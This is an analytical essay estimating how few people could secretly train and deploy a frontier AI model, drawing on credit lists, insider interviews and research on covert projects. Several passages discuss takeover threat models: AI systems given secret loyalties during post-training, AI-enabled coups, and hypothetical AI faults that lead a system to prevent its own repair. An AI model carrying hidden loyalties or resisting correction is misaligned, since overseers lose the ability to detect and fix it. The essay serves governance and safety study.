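# How Few People Could Secretly Train and Deploy a Frontier AI Model

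## What is being counted, and why the number matters

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability that exists at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build such models. Most of their employees do not work on training them, so a company's size is a poor guide to how many people the training takes. The question here is how few people could secretly train a frontier model and put it to use. The answer varies greatly depending on who we count, what they are hiding and what they have to start with.

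### From raw data to a working model

Developers start by collecting a huge amount of data from across the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful material, then put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large international panel of experts, this can take a lot of labour, much of it spent labelling data by hand.

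Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training run. The model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples, and picks up broad knowledge as it does. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, but few people direct it. Nathan Lambert, who has led post-training work at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that the people who make the final decisions on architecture and data are a bottleneck. He says enlarging that group "seems impossible", whereas a company can easily add people to acquire data or write tests.

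Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human judges supply some of that feedback, and automatic checks can supply it for mathematics and code. Post-training takes a moderate amount of computing power and a lot of labour, although developers have begun to reduce the labour by using artificially generated data.

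Developers evaluate the model between rounds of post-training, adjusting it and testing again until the results satisfy them. According to Lambert, a frontier laboratory has hundreds of target tests. Good scores can mislead, because models often do better under controlled conditions than in real use. Companies ordinarily fix some of these faults after release, by watching what goes wrong for users. A secret project would have no public users, so its own staff would have to find the faults.

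Running a finished model to answer requests or do tasks is called inference, or serving. Engineers first connect the model to other software, such as content filters or the tools that let it act as an agent. In internal deployment, the organisation that made a model uses it without releasing it to the public. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety research group Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first, and say some may never be released. A covert project would presumably work this way, so it would not need billing, customer support or a public product. It is hard to establish how many people internal deployment takes, because companies publish very little about it.

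### Credited, needed and in the know

The easiest headcount to find comes from the credits that some developers publish with a model. Below, "contributor" means anyone named in those credits, however much of their time they spent on the model. In a hypothetical case where 200 people each spent a tenth of their time on a model, the credits would list 200 names.

Those 200 people supplied only 20 full-time equivalents of labour, where one full-time equivalent is one person's full working time for the length of the project. That figure counts everyone's time equally, although some people matter far more than others. The core team consists of the people whose loss would stop or badly delay the training run.

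To assess secrecy, we also need to count the witting staff, who know what the project really is. Unwitting staff do necessary work without knowing. A technician who replaces failed chips or a contractor who labels data may well be unwitting. A chief executive or head of security may know everything but do no technical work, so a count of technical workers could miss some of the witting staff. Companies can also divide their staff into compartments, which are groups whose work is kept secret from everyone else.

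Confusing these counts leads people to overestimate or underestimate how many people are required. The fact that several hundred people built a model does not mean that several hundred would have to keep the secret, nor does a small core training team mean that the team could do everything alone. In the invented example, the work takes 20 full-time equivalents of labour, but 200 people are close enough to it to notice something odd.

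### What a project could hide, and from whom

A project might try to hide that it exists, but large-scale training makes this difficult because the chips need big buildings and a lot of power. The research group Epoch AI looks for such sites in satellite images and estimates their power use from the cooling equipment outside and on the roof, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such imagery as an independent check on what companies publish. But an image of a building is not enough to establish what runs inside it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that data centres serving weak models to consumers look much like data centres running powerful agents for internal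 use.

So a publicly known company could still hide how capable its newest model is. Outsiders can't follow an internal model's progress by using it, as they can with a public model. Stix and colleagues add that if the improvement comes from better software, it need not involve a sudden purchase of hardware. This kind of secrecy is already normal to some extent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guesses in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its developer announces it.

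A project could also be open about the model's existence but hide its purpose. In the extreme case, the model appears to serve its users or the state but in fact serves one person's interests. This is harder to hide from colleagues than from outsiders, because colleagues can see more. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, points out in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that employees may run their own tests on the model, that some have deeper tools for analysing it, and that records of the training data remain and can be inspected.

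A project's leaders may also have different reasons for hiding it from different audiences. They may fear that the public would turn against the project, that rival companies would race harder, that a foreign state would steal the model, or that their own government would shut the project down or take it over. A project can also stay hidden from one audience but not another. Kokotajlo gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He thinks the public might similarly be unaware of an AI project that the Chinese government knows a lot about.

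He also expects the leaders of such a project to tell the White House. A president who first learned of the project from an employee blowing the whistle might close it, while one who already knew would be inclined to treat the employee as a traitor. If he is right, a "secret" project could include part of a government, and telling a few more people could make the secret safer. This complicates any rule based only on the number of people who know.

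### Why a small number would be worrying

Kokotajlo uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects the first such system to be kept secret for some months, known only to a few teams in one compartment, the leadership and security staff. Meanwhile, its developers would use it to build stronger successors. Only "a few dozen people" would check whether the systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. That second group would hesitate to consult outside experts, because each one might leak the secret.

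Kokotajlo fears that a group this small, working in a hurry, would fail to make the system safe. Some faults in an AI system are harmless because people can notice and repair them, but others lead the system to prevent the repair. Once the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions, a single fault of the second kind could be catastrophic. He thinks the most likely outcome is a system that its makers wrongly believe is safe. If they were right, they would hold unprecedented power over everyone else. He proposes that companies report their best internal capabilities, publish their case for believing the system is safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. He estimates that this openness would bring ten to a thousand times more brainpower to the problem.

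The "few dozen" is a forecast, not a count of staff. It refers to the people who would check the system and does not estimate how many it would take to build one. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in the overall argument, and he allows that secrecy would fail if training turned out to depend on, for instance, learning from millions of customers. One commenter on the essay objected that openness would not spread power, since the government would take control. That objection concerns the remedy and does not address the worry about a few dozen tired people checking their own work.

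The other argument concerns people's power to refuse. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out policy and a workforce to keep the economy running. In the AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic regime because dissatisfaction was so widespread. Sufficiently advanced AI could remove this dependence on other people. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials and took orders from one person or a very small group, that person or group could seize a state without winning over many human supporters.

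The three say plainly that much of this depends on AI systems surpassing top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Such systems were well beyond anything that existed when they wrote in April 2025. At that time, however, they thought that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty took an AI developer so much technical work that somebody would probably notice. The number of people needed was, in effect, the check on the developer, and they expected that check to weaken as AI systems took over AI research.

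They did not establish how large that headcount is. Davidson said on AXRP that the people best placed to insert a secret loyalty would be those who do the final stages of post-training, ideally with help from whoever tests the model for hidden goals. He and his interviewer then agreed that neither knew much about the companies' internal structure.

### From headcount to lost expertise

If the number of people is a check on a covert project, it ought to work through a chain of effects. A project that needs more people has more possible leaks. The danger grows quickly even when each person is fairly reliable. Suppose each member of the witting staff has a 1 per cent chance of leaking during the project, independently of the others. With 20 people the chance of at least one leak is about 18 per cent, and with 200 it is about 87 per cent. (The 1 per cent is invented, and the arithmetic comes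 from no source.)

Leaders who fear leaks will want to screen and watch their staff. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked US National Security Agency documents in 2013, the agency came to treat every individual as a security risk, monitored its personnel for abnormal behaviour, and required two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Leaders of a covert AI project would also have to worry about objectors, people who would refuse to work on the project, obstruct it or report it if they knew its purpose. Excluding objectors would reduce the expertise available, because the talent pool for a given role may be small and some of the best people in it may be objectors.

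Each step in this argument could fail. If most of the staff can remain unwitting, few people may be able to reveal a large project's purpose. A leak may also achieve little. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility that the public would dismiss an employee's alarming post as more AI hype, though commenters replied that model outputs or internal correspondence would be much harder to dismiss. And a project that needed only ten people might require almost no screening, because its leader could pick people he already trusted. AI systems that took over part of the work would reduce the number of people a project needed.

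### Why there is no single minimum

A group with chips, working code and a strong earlier model needs people only for the next step. A group with none of these has far more to do and pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Groups that start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, fall in between because they skip pretraining. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another shortcut. Some researchers have used it to produce highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation cannot directly push the frontier forward, because the stronger model has to exist already.

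The target capability matters just as much. Lambert's rule of thumb on Interconnects is that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. The headcount of a project that copied a published method is therefore weak evidence of how many people a project would need if it were trying to overtake everyone else.

The remaining variable is time, which is an imperfect substitute for people. Ten people working for two years put in as many hours as twenty working for one. But the computing power used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a model that would match the best when the two-year project begins may be well behind by the time it is finished. The ten would also have to keep their secret for twice as long.

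## What the credit lists of published models show

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, had 31 authors. Five years later, Google wrote that more than 3,000 people had worked on its Gemini models. Training a frontier model took more work by then, but probably not a hundred times more. Much of the difference comes from who gets credit, so these lists are only a rough guide to how many people a secret project would need.

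### The lists so far

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) collected contributor counts for six models to estimate how many researchers a treaty against building superintelligence would have to track. The six counts add up to 2,708. Anthropic and xAI did not publish enough detail for a count, so they allowed for the missing companies and estimated the technical staff of all the top companies at roughly 5,000.

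Their figure for GPT-5 is 470. A hand count of the names below OpenAI's announcement gives 483, perhaps because OpenAI has edited the page since. The 3 per cent difference doesn't matter for this purpose.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) ends with detailed credits by role. The blogger Learning-AI counted 284 different names in them (*Glimpse into OpenAI Org from GPT4*, 2023). Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives a round number for everyone who helped develop Gemini, including operations staff. The credit list in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) is unusual because it sets a minimum amount of time for each kind of credit.

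Several reports from 2026 also have full lists. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, names 318 people. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), published three months later, names 591. Two Korean lists are far shorter, with 52 people in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and 43 in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

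| Model | Developer | Date of list | People named | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 284 | Learning-AI |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 2024 | 1,135 | Scher and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | Meta | July 2024 | 559 | Scher and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 199 | Scher and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | May 2025 | 177 | Scher and colleagues |
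| Gemini 2.5 | Google | July 2025 | over 3,000 | *Gemini 2.5* |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 168 | Scher and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 470 or 483 | Scher and colleagues; hand count |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | June 2026 | 318 | hand count of *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | July 2026 | 52 | hand count of Park and colleagues |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | August 2026 | 43 | hand count of Baek and colleagues |
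| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | September 2026 | 591 | hand count of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |

The largest number in the table is about seventy times the smallest. Capability explains some of this, since the two Korean models are not near the top of the field. But it can't explain why Google named over 3,000 people when OpenAI, a direct competitor, named fewer than 500. Some caution is also warranted in treating the 2026 rows as evidence about the frontier, because DeepSeek's researchers write that V4.1-Flash comes close to GPT-6 Astra in everyday use but that a gap remains on the hardest tasks.

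### Who does what

The headings in the credits don't reliably show how many people worked in each role, because the same people appear under several of them. Learning-AI counted 815 entries in GPT-4's credits for those 284 people, or almost three roles each on average, so adding up the headings would give nearly three times the real number. Learning-AI also found that evaluation and analysis of results took up an especially large part of the credits.

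The overlap is just as visible in OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), the credits for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI names five leads, one each for pretraining research, optimisation, alignment data, research engineering, and deployment research and evaluation. It names eight people for research on the model's architecture and 11 for distributed training infrastructure, the software that spreads a training run over many chips. By hand count, these 24 entries cover 19 people, two of whom are in all three groups. These groups are small for such central work, but they built on a text model that has its own credits.

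The list from Baek and colleagues gives the best breakdown of a whole project, because it is short and names each person once. Of the 43 people, 20 worked on data engineering, 18 on model engineering, two on computing infrastructure and three on business and compliance. Evaluation and safety have no heading, so whoever did that work is presumably among the model or data engineers. Nearly half the team worked on data, which may be partly because part of the project was funded through the data track of a Korean government programme for building national AI models. Two people is very few for infrastructure, so they probably relied on others to look after the machines.

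*K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a report on a group of open-source models unrelated to Kimi K2 or A.X K2, divides the data work more finely. It lists 11 core contributors for pretraining data and 30 for post-training data. It also lists 17 people for mid-training, a stage between the two that uses more carefully chosen material. The 58 entries again name only 35 people, seven of whom worked on all three stages (hand count). Post-training data involved almost three times as many people as pretraining data, which fits Lambert's remark about how easily a company can add people to acquire data. However, the credits don't record hours, so a few people may have done most of the work at any stage.

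DeepSeek credits people under two headings. *DeepSeek-V4* lists 270 names under research and engineering and 48 under business and compliance, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists 465 and 126. The division is not very firm, since six names under research and engineering in the first list are under business and compliance in the second. Some of the six may have changed jobs within three months, but it seems at least as likely that their work never fitted neatly under either heading.

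For o1, its first reasoning model, OpenAI instead ranked people by how much they mattered. Its credits for reasoning research name 21 "foundational contributors" and seven leaders, followed by a longer list of core contributors. These 28 people are about the closest thing to a core team in any published credits. Only 14 of the 21 foundational contributors are on OpenAI's list for GPT-5, which came out the following year and also has a reasoning mode (hand comparison). The other seven may have left or moved to other projects. Either way, OpenAI could build GPT-5 without crediting them, which suggests that not all the foundational contributors were irreplaceable once the method existed.

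### Names a secret project could do without

Business and compliance staff are 15 per cent of the names in *DeepSeek-V4* and 21 per cent in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. A project with no customers could drop most of them, although somebody would still have to buy the chips and pay for the electricity. We can't subtract these staff from the GPT-5 list because it doesn't give roles. It includes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer at the time, so it evidently extends well beyond the people who trained the model.

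Other people are listed for advice, or perhaps as a courtesy. Park and colleagues divide their 52 names into 39 core contributors and 13 others. Eleven of those 13 are academics at universities such as Stanford, New York University and KAIST, a Korean science university. Their suggestions may have been valuable, but Upstage could probably have trained the model without them. Park and colleagues also state that everyone within each group contributed equally. This polite convention leaves outsiders unable to tell which of the 39 the project depended on.

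Many credit lists also cover more than one model. Llama 3 is a "herd" of models, DeepSeek-V4 comes in Pro and Flash versions, and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 includes a smaller model and a more expensive one. A secret project might need only one model and could skip making cheaper versions for the public. The reduction in staff is hard to estimate because models in the same family share much of their code and data, so halving the number of models would not halve the number of people needed.

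People on a credit list should not be excluded from the count just because their experiments failed, since some of them did necessary work. Researchers try many ideas before a large training run and do not know in advance which will work. Once an idea is published, another team can copy it without repeating the failures, but a team trying to overtake the frontier would have failures of its own.

### People the lists leave out

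Data labellers are the most obvious omission, as neither of DeepSeek's lists has a heading for them. A short acknowledgement in *DeepSeek-V4* thanks one named tester and unnamed "other testers". The report also gives the results of 3,170 comparisons between V4-Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on business and other practical writing in Chinese, and another 2,837 on creative writing. If people judged these, they had a lot to read, and some of them may not be among the 318.

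No list includes the engineers who designed the chips or the people who wrote the public software and research that every developer uses. *DeepSeek-V4* cites cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of mathematical routines for its chips, and ZeRO, a method for splitting the memory needed to train a very large model across many chips. A secret project could use both without hiring anyone. The lists therefore understate the labour behind a model, but these omissions barely affect the number of possible leakers, because people can't reveal a project they have never heard of. A contractor who reads thousands of answers from an unreleased model might be able to reveal its existence.

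Former staff are harder to account for, because their work often stays inside the company, where newcomers can't download it. The V4 list marks ten people as having left DeepSeek. The list for V4.1-Flash, the successor to one of the V4 models, includes none of those ten but marks nine other people as departed (hand comparison). DeepSeek seems to credit people who leave during a project but not those who left before it, however much of their code is still in use.

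Developers can also reuse earlier work through the models themselves. In one stage of its post-training, V4.1-Flash learns from several "teacher" models, each strong in a different subject. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the best teacher for a subject may come from a different stage of development and have a different architecture. A group that started without these teachers would have to replace the work of the people who made them, whom the latest credit list may omit.

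### From names to full-time equivalents

We can make a rough conversion for Llama 3. Grattafiori and colleagues define core contributors as people who worked on Llama 3 for at least two-thirds of the project's runtime. Other contributors worked on it for at least one-fifth. If *c* of the 559 people were core contributors, the labour in full-time equivalents is

*a* × *c* + *b* × (559 − *c*),

where *a* is the average share of their time that core contributors gave and *b* is the average share for everyone else. On the simplest reading of Meta's definitions, *a* lies between two-thirds and 1, and *b* lies between one-fifth and two-thirds.

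Suppose that 200 people were core contributors and that both groups were in the middle of their ranges. The core contributors then supplied 200 × 5/6, or about 167 full-time equivalents. The other 359 supplied 359 × 13/30, or about 156. The total is 322, which is 58 per cent of the number of names. The next table has the results for other assumptions. (The conversion is arithmetic from Meta's definitions and the count of 559. The numbers of core contributors are assumptions.)

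| Core contributors (assumed) | Everyone at the minimum share | Middle of each range | Everyone at the maximum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 158 | 282 | 406 |
| 200 | 205 | 322 | 439 |
| 300 | 252 | 362 | 473 |

The estimate depends less on the number of core contributors than on how much time people gave. Going from 100 to 300 core contributors adds 80 to the middle estimate, while going from the lowest shares of time to the highest, with 200 core contributors, adds 234 to the estimate.

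Even the lowest figures may be too high, because Meta's definition of a core contributor is ambiguous. Working on something "for at least two-thirds of the runtime" could refer to calendar months instead of working hours. On that reading, somebody who spent one day a week on Llama 3 throughout the project would be a core contributor. If people gave the project half of their working week on average, the middle estimate falls from 322 to 161. Removing another 15 per cent for business and compliance staff, which is their share of DeepSeek-V4's list, gives 137. This last step is the weakest, because Meta's list may not have a similar share of such people. Still, each assumption is reasonable enough, and together they reduce 559 names to about a quarter as many full-time equivalents.

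Kimi K2's shorter list names 168 people. If they gave the same share of their time as Meta's contributors did in the main case, a rough estimate is that they supplied about 97 full-time equivalents. The lowest and highest shares give 62 and 132. The true figure might well be towards the top of that range, because people at a small company usually have fewer other projects.

These numbers estimate how much labour the companies used, which is not the least they could have used. Meta wanted a good model soon and had plenty of staff, so it had little reason to find out how few people could do the job. A project that replaced ten half-time specialists with five full-time generalists would use the same number of hours but might not be able to do the same work.

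### Why some Chinese lists are shorter

Apart from those of the Korean models, the three shortest lists in the table belong to Chinese models: Kimi K2 with 168 names, Qwen3 with 177 and DeepSeek-V3 with 199. These were capable models, and Scher and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3 as an example of one that was still near the state of the art in August 2025, about eight months after its release. Llama 3 has about three times as many names as DeepSeek-V3, and Gemini 1.5 has nearly six times as many.

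DeepSeek's recent reports are evidence against the idea that Chinese companies credit fewer kinds of work, since they name business and compliance staff whom many academic papers would leave out. Alibaba does list its core contributors separately. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) names 38 of them, followed by a considerably longer list of others, so counting only the core group would greatly understate the team's size. But the 177 for Qwen3 includes all contributors, so this separation can't explain why that list is short.

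Company size is probably a better explanation. Google can draw on people from across a huge organisation, and it credits them when it does. A young company has fewer people to credit. Google and OpenAI also had more products to connect their models to, so their lists include more people who had little to do with training.

Chinese developers may also have saved labour by following others. Lambert's rule of thumb about the extra cost of pushing the frontier implies shorter credit lists for any company that is catching up. This explanation is hard to rely on because DeepSeek also did original work. Its reports describe new architectures and ways of saving memory, and it is unclear how much effort it saved overall by coming second.

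DeepSeek's credit lists don't support a simple claim that Chinese teams are small. The company named 199 people for V3 at the end of 2024 and 591 for V4.1-Flash in September 2026, which is more than Meta named for Llama 3 or OpenAI for GPT-5. The number of researchers and engineers on its lists rose by 195 between June and September 2026 alone. The model's size does not obviously explain the increase. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, it has far fewer parameters than rivals such as Kimi K3. DeepSeek may have hired many people or become more generous with credit, but neither would mean that the minimum team had grown that much in three months.

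The short lists still give a rough upper limit on the number of people required under particular conditions. Fewer than 200 credited people, along with an unknown number of uncredited labellers and testers, produced models near the frontier in 2024 and 2025. They had chips, a company's support and, in DeepSeek's and Alibaba's cases, several earlier models of their own. The minimum for a project that started in the same position and aimed no higher can't have been much above 200. It could have been much lower, since none of these companies was trying to keep its team small.

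## How small a training team can be

People who have run training are a better source on the minimum team size than credit lists. Their estimates range from five people to hundreds, but they were mostly answering different questions.

### What insiders have said

In April 2025 OpenAI published a conversation between Sam Altman and three people who had worked on GPT-4.5. One of them, Alex Paino, said that about five to ten people could retrain GPT-4. He meant people at OpenAI, using the company's software and what it had learned in the two years since GPT-4 came out. His estimate is therefore for retraining an old model that was no longer near the best.

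Altman recalled that the work had taken hundreds of people the first time, but it is unclear which model he meant. Business Insider reported that he meant GPT-4. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-written notes on the conversation, says he meant GPT-4.5, which took "almost all of OpenAI's effort". If the notes are right, the contrast is less impressive, because it compares ten people rebuilding one model with hundreds building a harder one. GPT-4's credits list 284 names, which suggests that "hundreds" is roughly right for that model too.

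Google also had "probably" five people on the rota that kept the 40-day training run for Gemini 2.0 Flash going, Vlad Feinberg said on The Peterman Pod's *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead*. Feinberg leads an area of pretraining at Google DeepMind, and Flash is the smaller and faster line of Gemini models. The five worked in shifts across Paris and Mountain View, handed the job over each day and didn't get much sleep. If the data came in too slowly or some was missing, somebody had to fix the problem quickly because expensive chips were going to waste.

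Feinberg was describing only who looked after one run of one model, but at least one secondary account has turned this into a claim that five people could pretrain Gemini 2.0. That model probably also depended on people outside the rota. It has a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network handles each piece of text, and people at Google worried that it would answer too slowly. A new way of dividing the model's layers between chips helped make it fast enough. A member of Feinberg's team worked this out with a colleague and a few people from Google's team in Israel.

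Five people looks like a sensible minimum for watching a run around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so with one person on duty at a time, five people would each cover about 34 hours a week. Three would each cover 56, and two would each cover 84, for nearly six weeks. Feinberg said the job was very interactive "at the time", so it may need less attention now.

Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads pretraining for Gemini 3, gave a much larger number in December 2025. He said on the MAD Podcast that "maybe 150-200 people" work on pretraining day to day, across data, the model, infrastructure and evaluation, according to TeamDay's summary of the interview, *Inside Gemini 3*. That is how many people Google uses, and Borgeaud didn't say whether it could manage with fewer. His number also leaves out post-training, so the claim in TeamDay's headline that 200 researchers build the whole model is too broad.

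In *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (August 2025), the journalist Alex Heath asked David Luan how many people could "build and conceptualize training a frontier model, holistically". Luan, who led research and engineering at OpenAI when it made GPT-2 and GPT-3, said that he would trust "probably sub-150" with a giant computing budget. Luan was estimating the worldwide talent pool, and one project would need only a small part of it.

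### Whether a small team is a handicap

Luan also thinks that large training teams work badly. When a company builds a word processor, one person can work on saving files while another works on the interface, and they rarely get in each other's way. In a model, everything affects everything else. A choice in pretraining can change what works in reinforcement learning or how fast the finished model runs, sometimes unpredictably. Luan would therefore rather have "10 of the best" than 100 people of middling ability, and he called tiny teams with a lot of computing power the correct recipe for a frontier lab.

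Luan had some reason to like this view, as he was running a small laboratory at Amazon when he said it. Amazon has advertised for "a few dozen" people to join it. Heath suggested to Luan that Nova, Amazon's general-purpose model, was not discussed alongside GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Luan replied that a newcomer has to bet on the next change in training methods, which he expected to be agents. He left in 2026, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*, after his group had launched an agent service for Amazon's cloud customers. That launch doesn't show whether a few dozen people could build a frontier model.

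Lambert came to a similar conclusion from off-the-record conversations with leaders of frontier labs. On Interconnects he recommends that the core modelling team stay small even as the company grows, ideally in one room. He would add people only where they can work without constantly adjusting to everyone else. For example, one group could develop post-training methods while another works on the model's personality. He warns that having too many people "doing stuff" distracts a project from its goals.

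If Luan and Lambert are right, a covert project might lose less by having a small core team than we would expect. But this doesn't show that all of Google's 150 to 200 people are unnecessary. Many of them work on data and evaluation, where Lambert thinks extra people are easy to use. Without them, a project would presumably have worse data, and its staff would know less about the model.

### Why repeating a run takes so few people

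Luan told Heath that a frontier lab's job is to build a factory that keeps producing better models, and that training any one model is secondary. I think Paino's estimate is easiest to understand this way.

 Five to ten people could run the factory once, but it took far more people to build it.

Much of the factory is software. Feinberg's team works on distillation, using trillions of words and word fragments as training data. He told The Peterman Pod that the distillation software has gone through three or four generations, and that one rewrite took about four months. He can't imagine that Google would have got results like those of Gemini 3.0 Flash without it. Someone repeating a run inside Google would start with this software, but an equally skilled outsider would have to write a replacement.

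A repeat run also starts with a known recipe. Feinberg uses "recipe" to mean a rule that specifies, for a given amount of computing power, a complete way to train a model. Researchers test a recipe on small models and use the results to predict how it will do in a run bigger than any before. They get one attempt at full size, and methods that work on small models often fail on large ones. He compares this to practising on two small collections of images and then having to succeed on the first attempt at a much harder collection. When a team repeats a run, somebody has already tried the recipe at full size and seen the result.

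Finding the recipe takes a lot of failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that can copy a good deal from the leaders, use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. Staff time may be divided differently, but people still have to design the experiments and interpret the results, and a team that already has the recipe can skip most of this work.

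The machines are also easier to use the second time. According to Deciphr AI, new generations of hardware fail often at first, and the failure rate drops a lot once engineers understand the causes. OpenAI's staff began GPT-4.5 about two years before its release and spent roughly a year preparing for the training run. They had to change their software so that the run could use more than one cluster of chips. They still started training with many problems unsolved, because solving them all first would have taken too long.

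One of those problems shows what a later team would be spared. Several seemingly unrelated faults appeared during the run. The engineers voted on the likely cause, and the right answer got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple summing function in PyTorch, a public software library for training models. Most users would never run into it. An engineer found it by reading through rarely used parts of the code, and fixing it cleared up the other faults too. Anyone who repeats the run gets the corrected code.

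All this help comes from being inside the organisation, so Paino's estimate wouldn't apply if the same ten people left OpenAI with nothing but their memories. They would know which ideas work, but they would have to rebuild the software and learn how a different cluster behaves.

The same may be true if a company repeats its newest model instead of an old one, which is more worrying because the result would still be at or near the frontier. Paino didn't estimate how many people this would take. It would probably take more than retraining GPT-4, because the company has had less time to make the newest model's training routine. But the reasons above don't depend on the model being old, so a leading company might well be able to retrain its best model with a few dozen people or fewer.

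### Two checks on the difference

Lambert worked on Tülu 3, a set of openly documented post-training methods from the Allen Institute for AI. The project has more than 20 authors and ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024. The team used between 100 and 600 chips at a time and evaluated about 1,000 models, including competitors' models and unfinished versions. Lambert writes on Interconnects that two to four focused engineers could now apply the same kind of approach.

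If we count 20 authors, this is a five- to tenfold reduction, which roughly fits Lambert's tenfold rule of thumb for frontier work. It isn't separate evidence for the rule, since both are his own judgements. The authors may have had other work, in which case the real saving in labour is smaller.

Other examples come from people who had to copy without the original code. According to Epoch AI, a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, when little information about it was public. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less computing power. Knowing that something can be done seems to save a lot of effort. However, AlphaFold 2 is much narrower than a general-purpose model, and the companies that followed o1 had already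 built strong models.

### What small laboratories have managed

Small companies with strong models should be the best evidence of how small a training team can be, but few companies near the frontier are very small. DeepSeek used to be the obvious example, but it now lists too many contributors. The two Korean teams of about 50 people are far smaller, but their models are not near the frontier.

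Reflection AI, a newer company whose founders include two former DeepMind researchers, has already grown to about 320 employees, according to FutureSearch, which publishes automated forecasts. That is a rough figure for the whole company, so the training team must be smaller. FutureSearch also reports that Discovery Loop, founded by Jeff Dean and three other senior figures from Google, has a single job advertisement for a "small, in-person team". Founders with that much experience presumably have good reasons to think a small team can do important work, but the company is not yet an example of a small team producing a frontier model.

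Small laboratories may be behind for reasons that have little to do with their staff. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The essay concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't make up the whole difference by inventing better methods, copying them or training on the leaders' outputs, though a large breakthrough might change that.

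This makes the small companies' results hard to interpret. Perhaps 50 people can't reach the frontier however many chips they have, or perhaps the Korean teams would have reached it with ten times as many. Lambert's experience somewhat supports the second possibility. He says the biggest bottleneck on projects like Tülu 3 is computing power, followed by people willing to keep doing tedious experiments with data. A covert project inside a leading company would have few people and a great many chips, a combination that no small laboratory has tested in public.

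### Starting from somebody else's model

A group without its own training pipeline can start from an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these were about four months behind the frontier. Starting from one removes most of the labour of pretraining, such as choosing an architecture, collecting text from across the internet and monitoring a 40-day training run. At Google, pretraining occupies 150 to 200 people.

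That leaves post-training, testing and running the model. Tülu 3 started this way, from Meta's Llama 3.1. About 80 per cent of the experiments used the smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, and each finished within a day. Only a handful used the largest, with 405 billion. Lambert says that watching the chips was mostly idle time and that most of the hours probably went into preparing data. This sounds very different from Feinberg's 40 days, presumably because post-training runs were much shorter and a failed one wasted far less.

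The group would still have to make up the four months if it wanted a frontier model. Distillation could close part of that gap with very little human labour, because the stronger model writes the training examples. Epoch AI puts the number of tokens (fragments of text) needed to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, at about 4 billion. By comparison, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

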